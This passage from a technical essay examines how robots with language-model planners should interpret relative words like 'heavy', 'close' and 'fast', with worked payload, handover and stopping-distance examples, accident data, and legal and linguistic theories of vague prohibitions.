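| Average of all ten | | 81.9% | 65.4% |

The body score raised average success by about 16 percentage points, and the model did well on most arm lengths it hadn't trained on. The exception was 72 cm, the only length outside the training range, where success was 31 points lower than at 75 cm. The version without the body score also did much worse there, so the tasks may be much harder for a short arm. Still, good results between 75 and 110 cm are weak evidence about arms outside that range.

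These success rates also don't show how much the model relied on the stated arm length. It may have learned to position the robot close enough to objects for almost any of these arms to reach them. Giving the model a false length and seeing whether the plan changed would help settle this.

The example arm's 0.85 m reach is well within the trained range, so OmniEVA might position the arm well for picking up the 5 kg box. But the simulator checked reach, movement and obstacles, not payload. An engineer could add "The robot can lift 3 kg" to the prompt, but this training never penalised the model for ignoring such a sentence. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have trouble with constraints it wasn't trained on, such as the number of joints or the arm's mounting height.

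### A check outside the model

The remaining approach does not let the language model set physical limits. *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration for Grounded Robotic Manipulation* (Tankersley, Amiri Golilarz and Korivand, 2026) tests it on a simulated Franka Research 3, the arm used as an example throughout. A language model reads a summary of the scene and chooses which object to move, where to put it in relation to other objects, and what to avoid. It may not supply coordinates, gripper widths, safety margins or any other measurement needed for the movement, and a validator rejects plans that include them.

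Ordinary programs then calculate a grasp from the camera's depth data, check the arm's reach and possible collisions, and plan the path. If the language model's plan includes avoiding a cup, these programs calculate how much space to leave around it. After the movement, the system checks whether the arm lifted the object. If it didn't, the language model receives a description of the failure and can revise the plan, which has to pass the same checks.

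This system completed 37 of 40 simulated tasks, compared with 4 of 40 for a baseline that lacked only a vision-language model to help identify objects and interpret the scene. Both systems included the physical checks, so the gap shows how much the model helped and doesn't measure the value of the checks. The tasks also involved small coloured blocks and an open container, so they probably never tested the arm's payload limit.

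The checks that Tankersley and colleagues describe would consider whether the arm can reach the 5 kg box and grasp it without a collision. The stored description of each object includes its colour, shape and position but not its weight. If the box has a suitable handle, the arm could start to lift it, and the problem would show up only when the box didn't move as expected.

A payload check would fit easily into this design. A program would add the masses of the box and the gripper and reject the plan before the arm moves if the total is over 3 kg. The language model can't bypass this check, which is the main advantage over a rule in a prompt. But the check is reliable only if the masses it receives are accurate, and a full check would also have to account for distance and acceleration.

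### Unknown weights, new grippers and wear

People seldom know what a closed box weighs, so a command that states the weight, such as "Pick up the 5 kg box", is unusually helpful. A robot's own limits also change when someone fits a new gripper or its joints wear out. The table takes the methods as their designers describe them, without the additions suggested above, and compares how they would handle these changes.

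| Method | The weight is unknown | Someone fits a new gripper | The joints wear out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Estimates success from how similar-looking objects turned out | Needs new attempts with that gripper | Can adjust if the robot keeps learning from failures |
| AutoRT | A language model guesses whether the object outweighs a book | Someone has to revise the rule | Someone has to revise the rule |
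| EMOS and the ontologies | Do not consider weight | Software can reread an updated design file | The file still describes a new robot |
| PhysVLM | Does not consider weight | Software can recalculate the reachable area | The map does not show lost strength |
| OmniEVA | Does not consider weight | A new length can go in the prompt, but other changes may need training | Does not consider strength |
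| Tankersley and colleagues' checks | Can detect a failed lift | Someone has to update the model of the robot | Can detect a failed lift |

The limit should be easy to update when the robot's hardware changes. If a new gripper weighs 1.2 kg instead of 0.7 kg, the 2 kg box brings the total load to 3.2 kg, and the arm should no longer lift it. The payload check needs one new number. SayCan would have to learn the difference from failed attempts, and failing with a full box could damage the arm. An updated design file might record the new gripper's mass, but EMOS and the ontologies would discard it.

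If a robot doesn't know how much a box weighs, it can slowly increase its effort until the box leaves the floor or the force on a joint reaches a safe limit, much as AutoRT's robots pause under too much force. If the box is still on the floor at that limit, the robot can conclude that the box is too heavy for it to lift, whether the box weighs 5 or 15 kg. This test requires joint sensors and a box that is safe to disturb.

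Wear is harder to deal with, because the datasheet's 3 kg doesn't change as the arm ages. SayCan's estimate could follow the decline, but only after the arm had started to fail. Technicians could instead test the arm regularly with known weights and lower the figure in the payload check, without changing the planner.

### Feasibility and the meaning of "heavy"

A different command shows what these methods don't resolve. Suppose the speaker says "pick up the heavy box" in the storeroom with boxes of 2, 5 and 15 kg, meaning the 15 kg one. A system like SayCan might score the boxes as follows, again with invented numbers.

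| Box | Fits "the heavy box" | Estimated success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kg | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 5 kg | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2 kg | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The arm picks up the 2 kg box, the one that almost nobody would call heavy. Both sets of scores are reasonable, but multiplying them favors a box the arm can lift over the one the speaker meant. The arm should instead report that it can't lift the 15 kg box.

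EMOS, the ontologies, PhysVLM, OmniEVA, and the checks by Tankersley and colleagues deal with feasibility, and mostly with reach and grasping rather than weight. None defines "heavy". In SayCan, the word's meaning depends entirely on the language model's score, which the robot's experience doesn't change.

AutoRT comes closest to linking "heavy" to the robot, because its filter labels objects "too heavy" when they break the rule about books. But the worked examples in the prompt use the same phrase, so the model may only be copying it. The rule itself makes an explicit comparison with books, so applying it doesn't require interpreting "heavy". A model could follow the rule perfectly and still take a person's "heavy box" to mean heavy for an adult.

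Tankersley and colleagues' design makes the gap easy to overlook. Their planner's output has no field for a weight threshold, so the planner would have to interpret "heavy" by naming a box. If it chose the wrong standard, every later check could pass and the arm would move the wrong box without reporting an error. The plan does include a field for the planner's reason, where the planner could state that it took "heavy" to mean over 10 kg for a typical adult. A reviewer could then correct that standard without changing the payload limit.

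## When does each reading make a robot unsafe or useless?

When a robot applies the wrong body's standard for "heavy", "close" or "fast", the mistake often only wastes time. It becomes dangerous when someone relies on the word to keep a load, distance or speed within what a particular body can manage. The table gives one unsafe and one useless case for each word and each reading. These cases are hypothetical, as there appears to be no documented accident traced to this mistake.

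| Word | Human-relative reading (typical adult) | Robot-relative reading |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Unsafe: the arm that lifts 3 kg treats a 5 kg pot as light and drops it. Useless: the humanoid that lifts 20 kg leaves a 15 kg box that its owner bought it to carry. | Unsafe: the humanoid treats the 15 kg box as light and hands it to a frail person. Useless: when a dispatcher asks which parcels are too heavy for the courier, the arm flags every parcel over 3 kg. |
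| Close | Unsafe: the humanoid treats someone 1.5 m away as not close, although it couldn't stop in time. Useless: a robot keeps 1.2 m from a patient out of politeness, and its 0.85 m arm can't hand over a cup. | Unsafe: on "don't leave hot tea close to the toddler", the arm leaves it 0.9 m away, just over its own reach but one step for the child. Useless: on "put the cup close to her", the arm leaves it 0.8 m from a woman in bed who can't reach that far. |
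| Fast | Unsafe: on "don't walk fast", the humanoid carries the 15 kg box at an adult's walking pace and topples when it has to stop. Useless: on "don't move fast", an arm behind a fence keeps to the pace of a human hand, though nobody can get near it. | Unsafe: an arm passes someone's face at a speed that is slow for its motors but could injure the person. Useless: on "don't go fast", a guide robot keeps to half its top speed of 3 m/s and leaves an elderly visitor behind. |

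In each case, the standard is based on one body but the outcome depends on another. The pot is "light" for an adult, but the robot may drop it if its arm is too weak. A courier has to lift the parcel that is "too heavy" for the arm. Some outcomes depend on two bodies, either in turn, as when a robot hands a box to a person, or at once, as when a robot and a person walk towards each other. A standard based on only one of them can then fail, even if it is right for part of the task.

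### A pot that is light for an adult

A person clearing a kitchen says to a robot arm, "Put the light pots on the shelf, and I'll do the heavy ones." One pot weighs 5 kg with soup in it, and the planner classifies it as light, as some adults would. If the arm has a payload check or a force limit, it declines the lift or stops early, and the mistake only causes a delay.

Without either safeguard, the lift may begin well. At 0.4 m from the shoulder, the pot puts about 20 N·m on that joint, less than the 25 N·m that a 3 kg load exerts at full reach. At 0.7 m, on the way to the shelf, the torque reaches 34 N·m, which overloads the arm while the pot is in the air.

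The grip may fail sooner. Two fingers each squeezing with 70 N, at a friction coefficient of 0.4, can hold up to 56 N. The pot weighs 49 N, so the grip holds while the arm is still, but the pot slips if the arm accelerates upwards at more than about 1.4 m/s². The arm can therefore drop the pot after seeming to lift it successfully.

When an object is too heavy for a robot to carry, the robot can hand it to a person. The robot in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) did this, and the participant put the object on the shelf. This is sensible if the person is stronger than the robot. A healthy adult will usually find it easy to lift an object that is too heavy for the small arm, but may be injured by one that is too heavy for the humanoid.

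### Handing a heavy box to a frail person

Someone tells the humanoid, "Hand my father the light boxes." A 15 kg box is well under the robot's 20 kg limit, so the robot counts it as light and carries it over briskly. That may mislead the father about how heavy it is, since Zhou and colleagues found that people judged an object lighter when a robot arm moved it faster.

The box may also feel light at first, while the robot still bears most of the weight. *Biomechanics do not predict perceptual and cognitive consequences of force augmentation* (2026) provides indirect evidence for this. In the study, 31 people lifted boxes of 2.85 and 3.86 kg with and without an exosuit, a garment that assists the muscles. They estimated the weights as lower overall with the suit's help, although the effect depended strongly on their prior experience. Unlike an exosuit, the robot stops helping when it lets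 go.

A handover between people lasts about half a second on average, according to *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), so a robot has very little time to decide when to open its gripper if it is to seem natural. Robots use different rules for this. In the study with the overloaded robot, the gripper opened when the person pulled with a force of 3 N, or after 10 seconds if the pull never reached that force.

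Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, compared three rules for when a Franka Research 3 should release an object. Under the first, the gripper opened as soon as the contact force exceeded 1 N. Under the second, it waited until the person took 80% of the object's weight, or applied at least 0.5 N if the object was very light. Under their own rule, the robot moved the object slightly up and down, measured how the hand resisted, and let go once it was 99% confident that the person could support half the weight and resist small pushes in both directions.

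*Compliant Blind Handover Control for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes a more gradual transfer. The gripper keeps a light hold even after the person has taken the whole load, and opens fully only when it senses a slight pull.

The 15 kg box weighs 147 N, and the rules require very different amounts of strength before the robot lets go of it:

| When the gripper opens | Force the father has to apply |
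|---|---|
| On contact above 1 N | 1 N, the weight of 0.1 kg |
| On a 3 N pull, or after 10 seconds | 3 N, or none |
| When he can support half the weight | 74 N, the weight of 7.5 kg |
| When he takes 80% of the weight | 118 N, the weight of 12 kg |
| When he has taken all the weight and pulls slightly | 147 N, the weight of 15 kg |

If the father can hold 8 kg but not 15 kg, a robot following any of the first three rules would release the box into his hands, and the box would fall or pull him over.

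For ordinary objects, Li and colleagues' half-weight rule worked best. Twelve blindfolded participants did 120 handovers per rule, using 30 kinds of object. The robot let go only after the person had a firm grasp in 97.5% of handovers with the half-weight rule, compared with 67.5% with the 1 N rule and 65% with the 80% rule. With the 80% rule, the robot released light objects such as a toothbrush too early and often wouldn't release heavier ones unless people pulled up strongly. With the frail father, holding on to heavier objects until he pulled up strongly would be a safeguard.

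The researchers left out objects that were too heavy, so their results are good evidence that the robot can detect a firm grasp, but not that it can tell whether someone is strong enough to keep holding the object. Participants rated the 1 N rule, which often made the robot drop things, as slightly more usable than the researchers' method (67.9 against 63.5 out of 100), so a handover that feels convenient isn't necessarily safe.

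Research on how people hand things to each other suggests that the giver is responsible for the object's safety and the receiver for the timing, according to the review *Object Handovers* (2020). That division doesn't cover the receiver's safety. *Affordance-Aware Handovers with Human Arm Mobility Constraints* (2020) comes closer by adapting the handover to people with limited arm movement, choosing a grasp that suits what the person will do with the object and a position they can reach. But the father may be able to reach the box and still be too weak to hold it.

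### A person who isn't "close" by social standards

In the next example, which is invented, the outcome depends on both the robot's body and the person's. Someone tells the humanoid, "Stop if anyone comes close", and its planner sets the threshold for "close" at 1.2 m, the outer limit of Hall's personal distance. The humanoid is walking at 1.0 m/s with the 15 kg box, and it needs 0.1 s to react and another 1.0 s to stop without falling. A person comes round a shelf and walks towards it at 1.6 m/s.

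1. To stop in time, with the usual 0.30 m of allowances, the humanoid has to begin when the person is 2.66 m away. It keeps walking.
2. After 0.56 s the gap is 1.2 m. The person now counts as close, and the humanoid begins to stop.
3. They collide about half a second later. The humanoid is still moving at 0.6 m/s, more than twice the 0.24 m/s that the earlier contact example allowed for a robot with this load.

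At 0.4 m/s, with the same braking, the humanoid would need only 1.22 m, so the social standard would be almost right by coincidence. A developer who tested the robot only at that speed could easily miss the problem.

### Slow for the motors, too fast for a face

A robot can also go wrong by using its own speed as the standard. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two robot arms that insert and solder cables on a motor production line without a fence. When someone comes near, the arms slow to 70% of their normal speed. The researchers checked this robot-relative standard for "slow" against energy limits for parts of the human body. The faster arm's hand carries up to 0.295 J when slowed.

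| Body part | Energy limit | Slowed arm's energy as a share of the limit | Highest speed within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | 268% | 43% of normal |
| Hand | 0.49 J | 60% | 90% of normal |
| Lower arm | 1.30 J | 23% | Normal speed |
| Chest | 1.60 J | 18% | Normal speed |

The last column follows from the rule that energy rises with the square of speed. A movement slow enough for contact with the chest is much too fast for contact with the face. Kim and colleagues consider contact with the face unlikely, because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, below the head of a standing adult. But someone bending down, or a young child if the arm were in a home, could have their face at that height.

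The calculation also assumes blunt contact, so it does not cover the arm that holds a soldering iron. It does not cover dropped loads either. The 5 kg pot would land with 49 J of energy after falling 1 m, a hundred times the limit for a hand.

A robot moving at a harmless speed can still alarm people. *PRO-MIND* (2024) proposes monitoring a worker's attention and mental and physical state, then adjusting how near the robot comes and how it reacts. The robot's limits then depend on the person affected rather than on what its motors can do.

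### When the robot leaves the work to people

A reading that makes the robot useless can also lead to injuries. An owner tells the humanoid to leave anything heavy, meaning anything that would strain the robot. The humanoid instead judges weight by what would strain an adult, so it leaves the 15 kg box and a worker lifts it. If the worker has to hold the box 50 cm in front of the ankles, its weight exceeds the 11.5 kg that the NIOSH formula allows at that distance, even in otherwise ideal conditions.

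Strains of this kind are a problem around robots. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, of which 222 involved overexertion or similar bodily strain. These included injuries from lifting robot equipment and from repeatedly loading and unloading parts. The strain claims cost $10,121 each on average, nearly twice as much as claims for injuries from contact with objects and equipment. Leaving a load to a person therefore has a cost, though the figures don't show that a robot could have done the lifting.

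The robot arm makes the opposite mistake with the courier's parcels and flags too many. Suppose ten parcels weigh 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 18 and 26 kg, and the courier can manage up to 20 kg. The arm flags eight of them as heavy, though the courier needs help with only one. After a few days of this, the courier will probably ignore the flags, including the one on the 26 kg parcel.

Robots also lose work by stopping for people who are in no danger. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* reports on two working factory cells where people passing by could trigger a stop just by entering the protective field. A larger field allows the robot to move faster but catches more passers-by. The researchers' software records how people move around the cell, replays the recordings against several field sizes, and picks the size with the lowest

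cost = *c*ₛ × *λ* + *c*ₚ × (1 − *v*/*v*ₙ),

where *λ* is the rate of stops, *c*ₛ is the time each stop costs, *v* is the speed the field allows, *v*ₙ is the normal speed and *c*ₚ is the cost of moving slowly. With invented numbers, a large field that allows full speed but causes twelve 20-second stops an hour loses 240 s. A smaller field that limits the robot to 97% of its speed loses 108 s that way, plus 60 s for three stops, for a total of 168 s.

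According to the software, the protective distance in one of the real cells could shrink from 1.744 m to 1.435 m and still meet the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, but that is a small sample, and confidentiality agreements kept the researchers from publishing the full data. The companies were also reluctant to change a safety set-up that had passed its acceptance test, so needless stops may continue even where engineers know how to reduce them.

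Kim and colleagues measured the same kind of loss by replaying recordings from the production of ten motors with workers present. A rule that defined "close" as a fixed distance, stopping the robot whenever anything came within a 0.2 m margin around the table, added 23% to production time. Zones that grew and shrank with the speed of each part of the robot added 11%, and the slowdown and stop zones used in the factory added 9%. The researchers point out that they haven't certified their system's safety.

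### What accident records show

Most of the accident evidence comes from robots that people don't instruct in everyday language. In the Ohio claims, 301 people were hurt when an object or equipment struck them, and 144 when something caught or compressed them. The records describe each injury in one to three sentences, which would rarely be enough to reveal a misunderstood word. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), which examined 77 accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022, also calls for more detailed descriptions.

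The reported causes of recent incidents do not involve either reading of these words. In September 2026, a packing robot crushed a worker at a South Korean food factory, and the worker died four days later. Police presume that a colleague restarted the robot, mistakenly believing the worker had already come out from under it, according to 서울신문's *[속보] 로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026).

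Humanoids have also struck people in public. In *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, Prada (2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working as intended. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) describes a robot in China that kicked its developer and one in a Russian shop that made kicking movements towards a customer who had pushed it. The Russian robot may have been following its programming, reacting to the push or controlled by a remote operator. According to Mint, makers of humanoids say they know of no one killed or seriously hurt by one, but some models now weigh nearly 200 lb (91 kg) and could crush a person if they fell.

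Errors in tests with language models come closer to misreading a word. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), several models steered a four-legged robot. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 saw a small bin directly in front of the robot but misjudged its position, concluded that it was out of the way, and walked the robot into it.

Another task was to find a table about 25 feet (7.6 m) away and walk all the way up to it. The researchers counted stopping within 1 m of the table as success. The most common failure was stopping too far away. The models may have estimated the distance incorrectly, or they may have estimated it correctly and classified it as close enough.

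## Should prohibitions and task goals be read by different standards?

The prohibition "don't carry anything heavy near the children" and the task goal "put the heavy boxes on the bottom shelf", which describes a result the speaker wants, both depend on what counts as heavy. A mistake about the word has different consequences in each. If the humanoid drops a 15 kg box while carrying it past the children, a child may be badly hurt. If it puts the same box on the wrong shelf, someone has to move it later. So a robot could apply a more cautious standard to prohibitions than to task goals.

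The simplest version of the proposal is that a robot should interpret a prohibition by the standard of the body the prohibition protects. If the robot can't tell whose body that is, it should use the stricter of the plausible standards. For a task goal, it should use the standard the speaker most likely has in mind.

### Which body does a prohibition protect?

What a prohibition protects is often obvious. "Don't hand my father anything heavy" protects the father, and "Don't put anything heavy on the glass table" protects the table. A prohibition can also protect the robot, as AutoRT's rule against lifting anything heavier than a book presumably does, at least in part.

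The children are a harder case because the danger to them is being hit by a load, and even a box that an adult lifts easily could injure a toddler if it fell. The speaker probably hasn't worked this out and may be thinking of boxes that are heavy for an adult. The examples below use 10 kg as the human standard. The 15 kg box is heavy by that standard and by any lower one based on the children's bodies.

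"Leave the heavy boxes" also works as a prohibition, but the listener can't tell from it what the speaker wants to protect, if anything. If the speaker just wants to divide up the work, a mistake does little harm and there isn't much reason for caution.

### Which standard is stricter?

The stricter standard is the one that leaves the robot fewer permitted actions. For "not heavy" that means a lower weight limit, for "not close" a greater minimum distance, and for "not fast" a lower speed limit. Either the robot's standard or the person's can be stricter, as the table shows. The speeds in the table are invented, and the distances come from earlier examples.

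| Prohibition and robot | Robot's standard | Person's standard | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't carry anything heavy", humanoid | 20 kg | 10 kg | 10 kg (person's) |
| "Don't carry anything heavy", small arm | 3 kg | 10 kg | 3 kg (robot's) |
| "Don't get close to anyone", humanoid walking at 1.0 m/s with a box | 2.66 m to stop | 1.2 m for comfort | 2.66 m (robot's) |
| "Don't get close to anyone", arm moving at 0.25 m/s | 0.61 m to stop | 1.2 m for comfort | 1.2 m (person's) |
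| "Don't go fast", guide robot with an elderly visitor | 1.5 m/s, half its top speed | 0.8 m/s, the visitor's pace | 0.8 m/s (person's) |
| "Don't go fast", humanoid that may fall if it stops from a higher speed | 0.8 m/s | 1.4 m/s, an adult's pace | 0.8 m/s (robot's) |

A developer therefore can't make a robot cautious by always choosing the human-relative reading, or by always choosing the smaller number. The stricter reading of "close" also switches from the larger distance to the smaller one when an instruction requires closeness instead of forbidding it. For example, "Stay close to my mother on the stairs" is stricter at 0.5 m than at 1.2 m.

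### Permissions and mixed sentences

A permission usually implies a limit. Someone who says "you can carry the light boxes past the children" probably doesn't want the robot to carry the others past them. The cautious reading of "light" is then the one with the lower weight limit, as with "not heavy". In "you can go fast when nobody is close", the cautious reading combines a lower top speed with a greater distance from people. A robot that reads a permission too narrowly loses some time, but one that reads it too broadly may do what the speaker wanted to prevent.

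Some sentences combine a goal with a prohibition, such as "Put the heavy boxes on the bottom shelf, but don't carry anything heavy near the children." Under the proposal, the robot would use the most likely standard to choose the shelf and a cautious one to choose the route. It might put a 15 kg box on an upper shelf, because the speaker probably wouldn't count it as heavy for a robot, but still take the long way round to avoid the children.

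Two cautious readings can also conflict. "Stay close to my mother, but not too close" might require a robot to stay within 0.85 m of her, so that it can reach her, and far enough away to stop in time. The example arm's protective distance is 1.19 m at 1.0 m/s, so it can't follow the order at that speed. It could satisfy both parts by slowing to 0.25 m/s, which reduces the protective distance to 0.61 m.

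### When is the stricter reading worth its cost?

Following the stricter standard has a cost too, because the robot gives up some useful work. It can compare the two by acting only if

*B* > *p* × *C*,

where *B* is the benefit of the action, *p* is the probability that the action violates the prohibition, and *C* is the cost of a violation.

Suppose the humanoid has a 15 kg box to deliver, the only route leads past the children, and someone has told it not to carry anything heavy near them. "Heavy" starts at 20 kg by the standard of the robot's strength and at 10 kg by a human standard. The robot thinks there is a 30% chance that the speaker meant the human standard. Delivering the box has a benefit of 5, and a violation does 50 units of harm on the same scale. Carrying the box is a violation only by the human standard, so the expected harm is 0.3 × 50 = 15. That is more than the benefit,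 so the robot should not lift the box, even though the speaker more likely meant the 20 kg standard.

The robot should deliver the box if *p* is below *B*/*C*, which is 5/50, or 10%. If the speaker had said "heavy for you", the probability of the human standard might fall to 5%. The expected loss would then be 2.5, less than *B*, so the robot should make the delivery. It can deliver an 8 kg box whatever *p* is, because 8 kg isn't heavy by either standard.

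However, this calculation counts only the harm of breaking the speaker's rule. A falling box hurts a child just as much if the speaker meant 20 kg. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dropping the box on a child, and we count that injury as a harm of 10,000. The expected harm is 10, which exceeds the benefit of 5 even if *p* is zero. A robot therefore needs separate checks for physical danger and capability, and can't rely on its interpretation of "heavy" for either.

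### Sorting the shelves

The same method gives a different answer for "put the heavy boxes on the bottom shelf" if the speaker also expects the other boxes to go higher up. Suppose the probabilities are unchanged and the penalty is 2 whether the 15 kg box is wrongly put on the bottom shelf or wrongly put higher up.

| Where the box goes | Cost if "heavy" starts at 10 kg (30%) | Cost if "heavy" starts at 20 kg (70%) | Expected cost |
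|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom shelf | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Upper shelf | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |

The robot should use the upper shelf. When both mistakes cost the same, the likelier reading always wins.

In a real storeroom, the probabilities might well be reversed. People often keep heavy boxes low so nobody has to lift them down, which is a reason to think the speaker has a human standard in mind. If the human standard had a probability of 70%, the bottom shelf would be the better choice.

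The harms might not be equal either. If the harm of wrongly putting a heavy box on an upper shelf were 10, because it could fall on someone, the expected harm of using the upper shelf would be 0.3 × 10 = 3. The robot should then use the bottom shelf even at the original probabilities, treating a goal as cautiously as a prohibition.

A simple rule that reads prohibitions and task goals by different standards has trouble with some pairs of instructions. "Put the heavy boxes on the bottom shelf" and "don't put heavy boxes on the upper shelves" ask for almost the same thing, and it would be strange for the robot to use a different standard just because the speaker said "don't". The standard should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. Prohibitions deserve more caution on average because people often use them to prevent harm, so the robot can use the grammar as evidence of how bad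 a mistake would be, but shouldn't rely on it alone.

### Strict and tolerant uses of vague words

Some linguists and philosophers already distinguish stricter and looser uses of a vague word. In *Tolerant, Classical, Strict*, Cobreros, Egré and colleagues (2012) start with a sharp line between heavy and not heavy, then count two things as similar if the difference between them is too small to matter. Something is tolerantly heavy if it is similar to at least one thing on the heavy side of the line, and strictly heavy if everything similar to it is on the heavy side.

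Suppose the line is at 10 kg, boxes that differ by up to 2 kg count as similar, and there are boxes of every weight. A box is then tolerantly heavy above 8 kg and strictly heavy above 12 kg. Negation swaps the two notions:

*x* is strictly not heavy if and only if *x* is not even tolerantly heavy.

A robot that strictly obeys "don't carry anything heavy" therefore carries nothing over 8 kg. If it obeys tolerantly, it can carry up to 12 kg. A general theory of vague words gives the same direction of strictness as the table of prohibitions.

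Cobreros and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing between the two, called the strongest meaning hypothesis, which says that listeners take a sentence in its strongest sense unless that is impossible. The rule concerns statements, but one can extend it to orders. A robot can always obey the prohibition strictly, by carrying only boxes of 8 kg or less near the children. But if it has to sort an 11 kg box, which is both tolerantly heavy and tolerantly not heavy, the strict reading would require it to put the box on the bottom shelf and also keep it off that shelf. The robot then has to use the tolerant reading, which allows either shelf.

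Under the theory, the prohibition and the goal differ only because the sorting order applies to both the heavy and the lighter boxes. If the speaker doesn't care where the lighter boxes go, the robot can obey strictly by putting everything over 8 kg on the bottom shelf. The theory therefore doesn't support a looser standard for goals in general.

This rule runs into trouble when one sentence combines the two orders. Since the robot can obey the sorting part only tolerantly, the rule has it read the whole sentence tolerantly, and it could carry up to 12 kg past the children. Cobreros, Egré and colleagues (2015), in *Pragmatic Interpretations of Vague Expressions*, concede that their earlier rule fails for a similar sentence, "Adam is tall and Adam is not tall, and John is rich." Listeners should conclude that Adam is a borderline case but that John is clearly rich. The revised rule breaks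 a sentence into its basic claims and makes those as true as possible, so one borderline claim no longer weakens the rest. This would keep the robot's prohibition strict while leaving the choice of shelf open.

Experiments suggest that people use both the strict and the tolerant sense. In a study by Alxatib and Pelletier that Cobreros and colleagues discuss, 44.7% of participants agreed that a man of middling height was "tall and not tall". Of those, 32.4% rejected both "tall" and "not tall" when they judged the two separately. This fits the hypothesis, because the simple statements can be read strictly, while the contradiction can only be read tolerantly. Ripley found that people also accepted such contradictions about a circle that was neither clearly near a square nor clearly far from it. But participants in these studies only judged descriptions and were not asked to obey a prohibition.

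The theory also deals with the blurred area around a single threshold, whereas the humanoid has to choose between thresholds of 10 and 20 kg. In Sun and colleagues' terms, strict and tolerant readings address vagueness, while the question of whose body sets the standard is a matter of ambiguity. The strongest meaning hypothesis could cover both, since linguists first proposed it for sentences with several distinct meanings, such as "the children followed each other". It would favour 10 kg for the prohibition, but also for a one-way shelf order, so it can't justify judging goals by the most likely standard.

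### What is the rule for?

Judging a prohibition by the body it protects has a counterpart in law. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that, in a rule forbidding vehicles in a park, "vehicle" has a core of clear cases, such as cars, and a penumbra of doubtful ones, such as roller skates. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied by asking whether the rule would forbid mounting a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller held that the language of a rule could never settle a case by itself.

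Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes upright while waiting for a delayed train, and another has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Fuller suggests that a judge could fine the second man, release the first, and still be faithful to the law, which is aimed at people who use the station as a bedroom.

Using a rule's purpose to decide whether the 15 kg box is "heavy" doesn't require taking Fuller's side. As Fuller describes Hart's theory, a judge should consider a rule's purpose in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether a word applies. The box is in the penumbra of "heavy" as long as it is unclear whether the word is relative to the robot's body or a human's. Using the purpose to choose a body fills a gap in the rule's wording without overriding it.

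A more ambitious use of purpose would override them. A 6 kg iron pan carried at shoulder height may endanger the children more than 15 kg of books on a low trolley. Someone who followed the purpose alone would forbid the pan and allow the books. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, found that people don't follow purpose alone. They gave 272 volunteers a restaurant's rule against dogs and told them its purpose was to prevent nuisance to customers. The table shows how many thought each visitor had broken the rule.

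| What the customer brought | Judged to break the rule |
|---|---|
| Misbehaved dog | 96% |
| Quiet dog that looks like a toy | 90% |
| Guide dog | 48% |
| Robot dog | 27% |
| Cat | 23% |
| Goldfish | 7% |

Most people applied the rule to the quiet dog, although they didn't think the dog bothered anyone much. Across all the experiments, the wording affected judgements more than the purpose did, but both mattered. If people think about orders given to robots in the same way, they would expect a robot to use an order's purpose to decide where "heavy" starts, but not to ignore the word.

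Language models seem able to combine wording and purpose in much the same way. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, compared four models with 115 people on rules about dogs, vehicles, shoes and shooting animals. Wording and purpose both affected every model's judgements, even in new scenarios written after the models' training data ended. But those scenarios stated each rule's purpose, which a planner would have to infer. That seems easy when someone doesn't want heavy things near the children, but it may not be easy when someone says "leave the heavy boxes".

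Considering a rule's purpose can loosen the rule as well as tighten it, as the memorial truck shows, so purpose doesn't support using the stricter standard whenever the protected body is unclear. American law contains opposing principles on this point. Under the rule of lenity, courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the defendant (Congressional Research Service, 2025). But in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts should interpret safety legislation liberally to achieve its purpose.

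The safety principle is the better model for a robot. Solan (1998), in *Law, language, and lenity*, gives two reasons for lenity: people should have fair notice of what is a crime, and only the legislature should define crimes. Neither applies when a robot decides whether to carry a box, because nobody will punish the robot. Still, lenity shows that a narrow reading of a prohibition can be reasonable when the main risk is to the person who must obey it.

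### Do strict readings add up to refusal?

One objection is that a household may give a robot many prohibitions that are each reasonable alone but together leave it little to do. Suppose each of five prohibitions, strictly applied, excludes a fifth of the robot's useful tasks. If the exclusions are independent, about a third of the tasks remain (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

This objection succeeds against a policy of always using the stricter standard. It is weaker against the expected-loss rule, which lets the robot act when a violation is unlikely or would do little harm. The robot can also often do the job another way, for example by waiting until the children have left the room. *Whirlpool* supports a similar limit on refusal. After a worker fell to his death through a screen high above a factory floor, two colleagues refused an order to work on it. The Court upheld a regulation that protected such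 refusals only if workers reasonably feared death or serious injury and had no less drastic alternative.

More detailed rules can help too. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used software to add nuance to written rules for robots. For one set of rules, this raised agreement with people's judgements of what a robot should and shouldn't do from 68.7% to 80.6%. Agreement doesn't measure how often a robot refuses useful work, but a rule with sensible exceptions should cause fewer needless refusals.

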